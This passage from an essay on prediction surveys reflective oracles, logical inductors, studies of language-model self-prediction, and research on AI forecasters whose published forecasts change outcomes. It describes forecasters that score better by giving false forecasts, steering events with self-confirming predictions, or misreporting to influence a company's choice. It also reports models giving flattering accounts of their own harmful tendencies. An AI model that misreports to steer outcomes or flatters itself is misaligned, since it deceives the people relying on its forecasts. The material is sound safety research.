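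Scriven's theorem better fits situations such as poker or war, where being predictable is a disadvantage. A poker player deciding whether to bluff gains by doing what the opponent does not expect. An electorate as a whole has no such motive, although a few of its members might.

With a machine, an engineer can often tell by inspection how it will respond to a forecast. The box with two lamps falsifies every forecast, but changing two wires makes it confirm every one. A forecast may also affect things that can't receive it, because people can act on it. Scriven pointed out that a prediction of a comet's return might one day lead people to intercept and destroy the comet.

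## Machine predictors that give probabilities about themselves

Popper's predictor had to forecast its complete future state, give definite answers, finish before the event, and succeed at every such task. A machine that answers with probabilities doesn't give definite answers, and this seems to stop a contrarian from making every forecast wrong. Suppose a diner choosing between soup and salad always orders the dish that the forecaster didn't name. Any definite forecast will then be wrong. But if the forecaster instead announces a probability x that she will order soup, and she then orders soup with probability 1 − x, a forecast of 50% is correct, because x and 1 − x are equal when x is 0.5.

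A more determined diner can still defeat every forecast. She orders salad if the announced probability of soup is 50% or more, and soup if it is less. The true probability of soup is then always 0 or 1, and never matches the announced one.

Probabilities alone therefore don't remove the difficulty. Two theoretical constructions avoid it, and both are largely the work of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. A reflective oracle never gives the exact probability, so nobody can make their behaviour switch abruptly at an exact value. A logical inductor gives the probability, but it only has to be very nearly right in the long run.

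### Reflective oracles

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If the first is going to play heads, the second can foresee this and play tails, but then the first should have foreseen that and played tails too. If each program runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes, as when Scriven's predictor and chooser simulate each other. Wolpert's computers A and B are in effect playing this game, since A has to match B's digit and B has to differ from A's.

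In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) looked for a kind of prediction that both players could use. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer by itself. An oracle that can tell you which ordinary programs stop isn't enough, because in general it cannot predict programs that consult an oracle. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. These programs can also toss coins, so their output may be random.

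Every question has the same form: is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p? M can be any program that is sure to stop and output 0 or 1, and p can be any fraction from 0 to 1. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.

- If the probability is below p, it answers no.

- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, and may choose at random.

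Random answers are independent of each other, even when a program repeats a question.

With the last rule, the oracle can handle a program built to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose such a program, M, asks the oracle whether M will output 1 with a probability above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

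1. If 1 − q were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer yes. Then q would be 1 and 1 − q would be 0, which is not above 0.5.

2. If 1 − q were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer no. Then q would be 0 and 1 − q would be 1, which is not below 0.5.

3. So 1 − q is exactly 0.5. At that value the oracle may answer at random, and it answers yes half the time.

If M's query uses 0.8 instead, the same reasoning gives 1 − q = 0.8. The oracle then returns yes 20% of the time, and M outputs 1 the other 80%.

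None of these programs can do what the determined diner does, because none can find out the exact probability. A program can test whether the probability is above or below many thresholds, but when a threshold exactly equals the probability, the answers may be random.

One program is easy to settle, but the oracle has to be right about infinitely many programs, which may ask about one another. To prove that such an oracle exists, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano consider two endless lists of numbers. The first gives the probability of a yes to each question, and the second gives the probability that each program outputs 1. They then define a rule for correcting the lists:

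- To correct the second list, follow each program for one step. If the step is a coin toss, average the values of the two programs that could result. If it is a question to the oracle, average them using the probability of a yes from the first list.

- To correct the first list, apply the oracle's three rules to the values in the second.

A pair of lists that this procedure leaves unchanged describes a reflective oracle. The correct answer jumps from no to yes at p, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee that such a pair exists. But at p itself any mixture of yes and no is acceptable, which fills the jump with a vertical line on a graph. Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to rules that allow a range of values at some points, and a version of his theorem for infinitely many numbers completes the proof.

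Two programs that use the oracle to choose their best move in matching pennies will each play heads half the time. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues show that players of this kind always reach a Nash equilibrium, and that for each Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it.

A reflective oracle follows its rules for every program that is sure to stop, so it meets Popper's demand for a guarantee, though not his demand for certainty. Some of its forecasts are of little use. If a program does the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts, a forecast of 50% is right about the program's long-run behaviour, but on each run the program contradicts the answer it has just received.

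The oracle also meets the deadline only because it is imaginary. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the oracle's behaviour. In general nobody can tell how close the current guess is, so a real machine that imitated the oracle this way would have to drop the deadline as well. All the players must also use the same oracle, an assumption the paper describes as hard to justify.

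### Beliefs as prices

A program that has its own source code may still have to finish calculating to determine its output, just as people have to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π to learn what it is. They need more arithmetic, not more observations of the world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for assigning sensible probabilities to statements that could be settled by calculation, before anyone has done the calculation. These statements can be about numbers, what computer programs will do, or the method's own probabilities.

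Each day the program sets a price for shares in mathematical sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another.

Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is any strategy generated by an efficient program, one whose running time for producing the orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a limit. A *logical inductor* is a program whose prices no trader can exploit. Traders may make some money while the prices are still bad, but they can't make unlimited gains without risking unlimited losses.

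Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a program exists by describing one. Each day it combines a growing number of traders, each with a limited budget, into a single large trader. The proof then uses a rule that raises the price of a sentence if the large trader would buy at that price and lowers it if the trader would sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. Traders' orders have to change continuously with the price, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that there are prices the rule doesn't change. At those prices the large trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit from either.

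The program searches for prices close enough to these that the large trader can gain at most $1/2ⁿ on day n. The limit is 50 cents on the first day and 25 cents on the second, so the trader's total gain never exceeds $1. As with the K29 algorithm, the continuity comes from the method itself.

### "My probability for this sentence is below 0.5"

One test uses Gödel's technique for making sentences refer to themselves. For each day n, take the sentence "On day n, my probability for this sentence is below 0.5". As with the determined diner, no prediction is correct, because the sentence is true if the predictor gives it a probability below 0.5 and false otherwise.

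| Price on day n | Is the sentence true? | What a share pays | Profitable trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | yes | $1 | buy, and gain 70 cents |
| 50 cents | no | nothing | sell, and gain 50 cents |
| 70 cents | no | nothing | sell, and gain 70 cents |

If the price of each new sentence were 30 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 70 cents each time, without limit. If the price were always 70 cents, a trader could sell every day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices must therefore approach 50 cents.

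Orders have to change continuously with the price, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying just below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above, even though the table suggests that this would be profitable. The price ends up so close to 50 cents that efficient traders cannot tell which side it will fall on. Some of the sentences are true and others false, and the proportion of true ones keeps returning close to one half.

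If the sentence mentions 0.8 instead of 0.5, the price approaches 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a question from a friend who has a brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, you have a reason to doubt it, and if you doubt it, you have a reason to believe it, so your belief moves towards 80%. These corrections settle on an uncertain belief, whereas MacKay expected them to go on without end.

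Like the calibrated mixtures in Perdomo's work, these prices are hard to fault on average but give little information about any single case. Each sentence is either true or false, and once day n has passed, anyone with enough computing power can find out which by calculating that day's price exactly.

### What a logical inductor knows about itself, and when

On questions without this built-in contradiction, a logical inductor learns to estimate its own probabilities well. Suppose that no efficient program can guess late digits of π better than chance. Then the probability that the inductor gives on day n to "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10%. The inductor also becomes almost certain that this probability is between 5% and 15%. There is no such guarantee for the range from 10% to 20%, because the probability may be just above or just below 10%.

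The general theorem has the same form for any range that an efficient procedure can specify. Over time, the inductor comes to assign a probability close to 1 to the statement that its probability for a sentence is in the range if it is clearly inside, and close to 0 if it is clearly outside. The margin around the edges where this can fail shrinks over time, but it never has to disappear. The self-referring sentences don't contradict the theorem because their probabilities stay within that margin.

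A logical inductor also learns to avoid predictable changes in its probabilities. If it can predict that its probability for a sentence will be higher next month, it raises that probability now. It also largely trusts its future probabilities. If it supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95%, then under that supposition it gives the sentence at least about 95% today. The self-referring sentences are an exception. If we tell it that its future probability for "my probability will be below 0.5" will be exactly 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability close to 0, since 0.5 is not below 0.5. If we tell it only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence about 0.5.

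Like the computer in Popper's argument from Gödel, a logical inductor cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. But if they are, then on every late enough day n it gives a probability close to 1 that no proof of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction. Here f can be any function that a program can calculate, however fast it grows. The inductor never gives a probability of 1 that the axioms are consistent.

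None of these results gives a day by which it must hold. Even if the prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, the program would still count as a logical inductor, because traders could make only a limited profit in that time. Garrabrant and colleagues say the known bounds on its speed of learning are poor, and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

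A logical inductor therefore gives probabilities instead of certain predictions, and its guarantee covers long sequences of cases rather than any particular case. It meets Popper's deadline in one sense, since it gives a probability for day n by day n, but its probabilities don't have to be good by any particular day. Unlike a reflective oracle, it is an ordinary program that a real computer could run, though far too slowly to be useful.

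### Asking a language model what it would answer

Researchers can directly test the predictions that language models, the programs behind chatbots, make about themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues gave models a prompt and, instead of having them answer it, asked questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" In a separate conversation, they had the model answer the prompt and checked whether the prediction matched. They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked to predict the whole answer could simply answer the prompt. They also didn't let the models write out any reasoning first.

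This task is easier than Popper's because the model predicts only one property of one answer. The forecast also never enters the conversation in which the model answers the prompt, so it is a private prediction that the model cannot deliberately contradict.

Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

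They also trained each model on examples of another model's behaviour. Llama 70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, but GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, predicted Llama's answers correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted them correctly 36.6% of the time. Training on more examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

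The trained models' probabilities were informative too. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give a 70% probability that the second letter of its answer is "a". On questions of this type, training on its own behaviour reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while another model trained to predict Llama had an error of 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so they did not reveal these probabilities.

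In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The models could not predict properties of long answers, such as the length of a response, the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be favourable. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally working out what it would say and then extracting the property. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces, which may be enough to work out one word and find its second letter, but not to compose a whole review. If this is right, the models are limited by the need to answer in time, even though their predictions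 need not be completely detailed, certain or guaranteed to succeed.

### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

Critics have questioned whether the advantage comes from special access to the model's own workings. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that models differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, which could make a model look better at predicting itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) attributes most of the apparent advantage in tests of judgements about language to how similar the models were to each other.

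A related test concerns "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether four models judged their own temperature better than that of other models. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they did not.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that even special access would not be introspection in a strong sense, because a model that works out its own answer in advance uses its internal states but need not have any representation of them. This objection matters for claims about self-awareness but much less for predictability, since a model that correctly works out its answer in advance has predicted it.

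Some newer results favour the models. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four tasks without training them to predict themselves. The tasks included naming one of the first ten words of their answer and forecasting their choice in an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. GPT 5.2's immediate forecasts of what it would choose after reasoning matched its eventual choices more closely than its immediate answers to the dilemmas did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict that behaviour more than explanations from other models do, even when the other models are stronger.

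Other recent tests found large mistakes in models' predictions about themselves. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro an arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. Both solved it, but when the researchers added a misleading sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. Both had predicted that the added sentence would not change their answer. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its solution to a programming problem would use certain built-in functions, but only one of its five solutions did.

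Training again helped, but Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama better than a trained Llama predicted itself. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models on the results of thousands of experiments with edited prompts. In one of these, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 trials when two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". After training, the models were better at predicting the effects of kinds of edits they had not seen.

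Much of the disagreement fades if we separate predicting a single answer from predicting a general tendency. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve model versions to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed. They measured success by the correlation between forecasts and behaviour, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

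| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model is asked about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model is asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model is asked about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, given the same questions | 0.35 |
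| How other models actually behaved, averaged | 0.53 |

A forecaster can therefore learn more about how a model tends to behave by looking at other models' behaviour than by asking the model itself. The models' answers about themselves were also flattering. Given only a description, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. More advanced models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at this than smaller ones.

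Yet Blandfort and Pawar also confirmed Binder and colleagues' finding about single answers. After similar training, a newer Llama model's accuracy on single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for new kinds of prompt, while its forecasts of its general tendencies hardly improved. They suggest that a model works out the second word of an answer while producing the answer, so training can teach it to report that word. But no single calculation contains the rate at which the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations.

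### Training a model on its own record

Training a model to predict itself can also change the behavior it has to predict. Blandfort and Pawar measured how readily models say yes regardless of the question, before and after training them on their own records. The training changed this tendency by an average of about 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B, so the trained Llama was partly describing the model as it was before training. In Gemma-4-31B, the average change was only about 5 points.

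Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. If T(b) is a model's behaviour after training on a record of behaviour b, the record is still accurate after training only if T(b) = b. Engineers face the same condition when they retrain a forecasting model on the behaviour it has influenced. Here the model forecasts its own behaviour, and training it to do so changes that behaviour. Gemma came close to a fixed point after one round because its behaviour hardly changed.

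Heavier or more disruptive training should make this worse, and light training may avoid it. Zeng and colleagues mostly used records made before training began. Updating the records during training made no significant difference to the results, which suggests their training changed the models' behaviour very little.

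## AI forecasters with several self-consistent answers, or none

The theorem of Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani guarantees at least one correct public forecast if people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast. It doesn't determine which one to publish if there are several, or who should choose. This matters for an AI system whose forecasts many people read and act on. Engineers usually train such a system to be accurate, and some correct forecasts earn a better accuracy score than others.

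### One bank, three true forecasts

Suppose an AI system publishes the chance p that a certain bank will suffer a run this month, and depositors react so that the chance becomes

R(p) = p − (p − 0.05)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.95)

The product is zero when p is 5%, 50% or 95%, so each of these forecasts is true once the system publishes it. Suppose also that the chance would be 40% if the system published nothing. The example is a variant of one in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), where the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%.

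The expected squared error of a forecast p is the sum of two parts:

(p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p))

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the true chance, and the second measures how uncertain the event is even for someone who knows that chance. At a fixed point the first part is zero, which leaves p(1 − p).

| Forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
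| 0% | 2.4% | 0.024 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |
| 100% | 97.6% | 0.024 |

A system that compares only the three true forecasts by expected error will reject 50%. It has no reason to choose between 5% and 95%, although the bank will probably survive if the forecast is 5% and fail if it is 95%. Stuart Armstrong, who has written about AI systems that only answer questions, warned in 2019 that a self-confirming prediction can be arbitrarily bad for the people it affects.

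Scoring rules other than squared error also favor extreme fixed points. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster whose report can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting what it believes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any such rule, the best-scoring fixed point for a yes-or-no question is either the lowest or the highest.

The table also shows a worse problem. Announcing 0% is false, but it halves the expected error of the true forecast of 5%.

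### Why a false forecast can score better

Suppose the forecaster starts from the true answer of 5% and lowers its report by a small amount d. The first part of the error grows in proportion to d², while the second part falls in proportion to d, because the lower forecast makes a run less likely and the outcome easier to predict. If d is small enough, the second part falls by more than the first part grows, so the total error falls. A small change in one direction also reduces the error at any other fixed point between 0% and 100%, unless the fixed point is exactly 50% or R is flat there.

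Let s be the steepness of R at p. A little calculus shows that the best report, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, satisfies

p − R(p) = s(p − 0.5)

If each extra point in the forecast raises the true chance by a tenth of a point, and a forecaster's best report is 90%, the event's true chance is 86%. The gap between the best report and the true chance can't exceed half the rate at which the chance responds to the forecast, which here gives a limit of five percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for scoring rules in general. They also prove that if a smooth reaction is drawn at random, under mild conditions on how it is drawn, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%.

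Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. Language models learn from a logarithmic rule, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens. Under that rule, the best report about the bank is roughly 0.9%, and the chance of a run is then 2.8%. For yes-or-no questions, someone who knows a limit on how steep R can be can design a rule that makes the misreport as small as they like. But that rule has to reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They also prove that, with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given steepness.

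Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring only the first part of the error. All three fixed points would then score a perfect zero, and announcing 0% would score worse. But nobody observes R(p) directly, so their method estimates it from what happens after a forecast, and needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions. It could work for a system that makes the same kind of forecast about thousands of patients, but this month's run on this bank happens at most once.

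Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, defines honesty differently, as reporting the chance the event would have if nobody heard the forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance if left alone, and publishing a forecast moves that chance a quarter of the way towards the forecast. Under squared error, the best report is 80%, which raises the chance to 72.5%. Chan adds audits that penalise misreporting. If the expected penalty is half the squared difference between the report and 70%, the best report falls to 75%. Chan proves that no strictly proper rule makes 70% the best report, however heavy the penalty.

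A flat fee combined with an audit penalty works, since the forecaster then has nothing to gain from the outcome. But Chan doubts that this would work for algorithms, because it is unclear how to penalize one. The auditor would also need some way to tell how likely the outcome was before the forecast.

The two standards of honesty can conflict. In Chan's other model, confident forecasts make an event less certain, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home. If she has a 90% chance without a published forecast, publishing 90% lowers it to about 64%. Chan would count 90% as the honest report, while Oesterheld and colleagues would want the fixed point, about 78%. A reader who wants to know her actual chance needs the fixed point, because it stays accurate once published.

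### What training would produce

These theorems describe the best-scoring report, but a trained system may never find it. If engineers train a forecaster only on records from before it existed, its forecasts didn't affect those outcomes, so the training doesn't directly reward it for influencing events. It might still learn to reason about its influence in some other way.

Retraining the system on its own results instead leads to a self-consistent forecast that depends on the starting point, regardless of the score. Suppose the engineers publish 40%, measure how often runs follow at similar banks, publish that frequency next, and repeat the process. The forecast falls to 38%, then 36%, and eventually settles at 5%. If they start from 60%, it rises to 95%. But if they publish many different forecasts and keep the one with the smallest error, they will end up with 0% or 100%.

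Oesterheld and colleagues recommend methods of the first kind, which adjust the forecast to match the outcome without adjusting the outcome to match the forecast. They show that a prediction market behaves similarly if every trader is small, because no trader can move the price enough to profit much by changing the event. The resulting fixed point can still be a bad one. For example, the bank that started at 60% still fails.

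In Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the staff of a fictional company discuss whether their all-purpose forecasting machine will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. A mathematician in the story points out that many algorithms would not reliably find a fixed point and might cycle or wander forever.

One reply to the story, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, considers a machine that falls into Popper's regress by simulating itself, but argues that a forecaster with no model of itself can also drift towards self-fulfilling answers if it believes that some device exists whose predictions always come true. If it drafts a forecast, works out what would happen if the device announced it, and revises the draft until the two agree, it is searching for a fixed point. Removing a system's knowledge of itself would therefore not be enough to prevent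 self-fulfilling forecasts. In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised the problem again in their work on conditioning predictive models, which means giving a language model a description of a situation and using its continuation as a forecast.

Theory is well ahead of experiment on this question. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random reactions to a forecast with five possible outcomes, and for 948 of them calculated the report with the best squared-error score. The reported probabilities were, on average, a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the resulting ones. Large misreports are therefore common among the best reports in a simple model, but a trained system would not necessarily make them, since the researchers computed the best reports directly without training a forecaster.

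*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment on people who receive forecasts. Participants chose between taking one box and taking two, over five rounds. After each round they saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and their winnings. They didn't know that the AI made the same prediction every time. Its accuracy rose significantly over the rounds when it always predicted two boxes, because people changed their choices, but stayed about the same when it always predicted one.

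The AI could not have been steering anyone deliberately, since its output never changed. But someone who saw only its success rate might have thought it was learning. People could make the same mistake about a real forecaster, so a rising success rate is weak evidence of skill if the people concerned can see the forecasts.

### Asking a different question

Some proposals avoid the choice between fixed points by changing what the forecaster has to predict. In a simplified Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing only if the published chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens. No published probability is correct, because anything up to 50% guarantees an outbreak and anything higher prevents it.

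Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed an AI "oracle" that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. The answer stays hidden on a few randomly chosen occasions, and the system is scored only on those, so it gains nothing by influencing its readers. In the Covid example it would answer 100%, and the officials would prevent the outbreak.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the condition "assuming I never learn this answer" is false as soon as someone reads the answer, so the forecast doesn't describe the actual world. The objection is good if readers want to know what will happen to them. It matters less to the officials, who can use the answer as a warning about what will happen if they do nothing.

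A forecaster could also give that warning openly, by publishing two conditional forecasts, a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The officials choose distancing, and both forecasts are correct. Boeken and colleagues prove that when we know only which things can influence which, correct conditional forecasts are guaranteed if and only if the condition blocks every route by which the forecast could influence the outcome. A decision about distancing may do that. A useful condition is harder to find for a bank run, where the depositors' reaction is the outcome.

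Conditional forecasts also give forecasters a new opportunity to misreport. Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the better forecast. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second 25%. If the forecaster reports these probabilities, the company launches the first product, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first and 25% for the second, the company launches the second, and the expected squared error falls to 0.1875. The company never launches the first product, so it never finds out that the 20% forecast was false.

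Boeken and colleagues show that paying the forecaster according to the company's success removes the reason to lie about which product is better. A small extra payment for accuracy then encourages it to give a correct figure for the product the company launches. But tying payment to the company's success gives the forecaster a stake in what happens, which some designers of AI forecasters want to avoid.

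### Forecasters without a stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates predicting from deciding what to publish. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the effects of its published answers may not influence its training. It can still answer questions such as "How likely is a run if we publish 95%?". A separate program, the "scaffold", chooses what to publish using written criteria that people can audit.

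If several forecasts would come true, the scaffold may choose the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm, which for the bank is 5%. This choice deliberately influences events, but people can inspect the reason for it. They may disagree about what counts as harm, especially when the forecast is about an election.

If no forecast would come true, the scaffold can choose the one with the smallest gap between forecast and outcome. In the Covid example, that is 50%, which would be wrong by 50 points and lead to an outbreak. Publishing 51% would be wrong by 51 points but would prevent the outbreak. If the scaffold uses only the gap, a trivial difference in accuracy can therefore determine whether there is an outbreak, so it needs the criterion about harm here too.

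Requiring true forecasts doesn't prevent steering either. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a marker moves one step left or right each turn. If the forecaster gives a step to the right any probability from 25% to 75%, that becomes the actual probability. Using only true forecasts, it could steer the marker towards a chosen spot by announcing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of the spot and 25% whenever it is to the right.

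Bengio and colleagues therefore want training to treat equally likely futures alike. A forecaster that treats left and right as mirror images can't pull the marker from every position towards a spot ten steps to the right, because it would have to pull equally towards the spot ten steps to the left. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still pull the marker to the centre, which is its own mirror image.

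Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar error, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. They don't prove that either quantity is small. They argue that dangerous predictors are rare because they would need many coordinated errors, and that training without any reward for consequences wouldn't favor them. They set out requirements for a system trained this way but have not tested one.

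Heitzig thinks that choosing among self-consistent answers is itself a form of agency, and would take that choice away from the system. The system would instead publish a range of probabilities, calculated by a rule that people fix beforehand. The rule picks the smallest range for which the resulting chance stays within the range, whichever part of it readers adopt as their belief.

If a higher forecast never lowers the chance, and announcing a range never causes a more extreme reaction than its individual values would, the answer is a range with two known ends. One end is the chance if the system declines to answer, and the other is the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there. For the bank, the range is 5% to 40%. If the chance without an answer were 60%, the range would be 60% to 95%.

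The rule leaves the system no choice, but a small change in the starting point can change the result a lot. A bank that starts with a 49% chance of a run gets a range of 5% to 49%, and one that starts with a 51% chance gets 51% to 95%. Heitzig also considers a version that includes every fixed point, which gives 5% to 95% for the bank. That range favours none of the true forecasts, but it gives depositors almost no information. The system's designers have to choose which version to use, so they exercise discretion instead of the system.

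### If the forecaster had said something else

To compare possible forecasts, a system needs the value of R(p) even for forecasts it won't publish. This raises a puzzle if the system is deterministic. Suppose its code and data lead it to print "5%", and it evaluates what would happen if it printed "95%". A complete description of its code and data implies that it prints "5%", so assuming that it prints "95%" contradicts the description.

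In ordinary logic, "if this program prints 95%, there will be a run" and "if this program prints 95%, there will be no run" are both true simply because the program doesn't print 95%. Probabilities don't help, because calculating the chance of a run *given* that the program prints 95% means dividing by the probability that it prints 95%, which is zero.

A forecaster that hasn't yet worked out its own output can give a small positive probability to printing 95%, which makes the fraction meaningful. But the fraction may then measure something other than the effect of publishing that forecast. The forecaster would be more likely to print 95% if the bank's accounts were terrible, and a bank with terrible accounts is likely to suffer a run whatever anyone publishes.

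"95%" could have appeared in at least three ways. Someone could have changed the message after the program printed it, the programmers could have written different code, or the bank's accounts could have been worse. Depositors who respond only to the number would react the same way in the first two cases, but in the third the bank itself is different. Depositors who have their own copy of the program might notice the changed message and ignore it. R(95%) therefore has no definite value until we say which change we mean. We could, for example, treat the published forecast as set from outside, as Bengio and colleagues do, or have the system occasionally publish a random one.

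The choice affects what the forecaster reports. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecaster that holds the chance of the event fixed while it compares possible reports can settle only on a fixed point. If it takes the chance of a run to be 5%, no report looks better than 5%, but if it lets the chance vary with the report, 0% looks better than 5%.

MacKay described forecasts that are true if the person they concern believes them, and each of the three bank forecasts is true if the system publishes it. None has what he called an unconditional claim to assent, because the chance would be 40% if the depositors ignored the forecast. He saw that a person could be right to believe any one of several things about the future, even if every event has a cause, and that a forecast can be correct even if the outcome was not settled independently of it. Designers of AI forecasters face the same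 situation, except that the forecaster has to choose which statement to make as well as judge whether it would be true.

MacKay's argument doesn't explain how to evaluate answers that nobody gives. His scientist is outside the diner's brain and can calculate what it would do in state 2, even if it never enters that state. A forecaster considering its own output isn't separate in this way, because its calculation of what would happen if it printed "95%" is part of the program that prints "5%". MacKay also didn't specify what else would have to be different for the diner to reject a forecast she was always going to believe, which is the weakness Hasker had found.

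Even after we settle what R(95%) means, its value is hard to learn. If the system publishes 5% and no run follows, we have no direct evidence of what would have happened if it had published 95%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never give a reason to replace it. Heitzig leaves open how a system should estimate reactions to reports it never makes.
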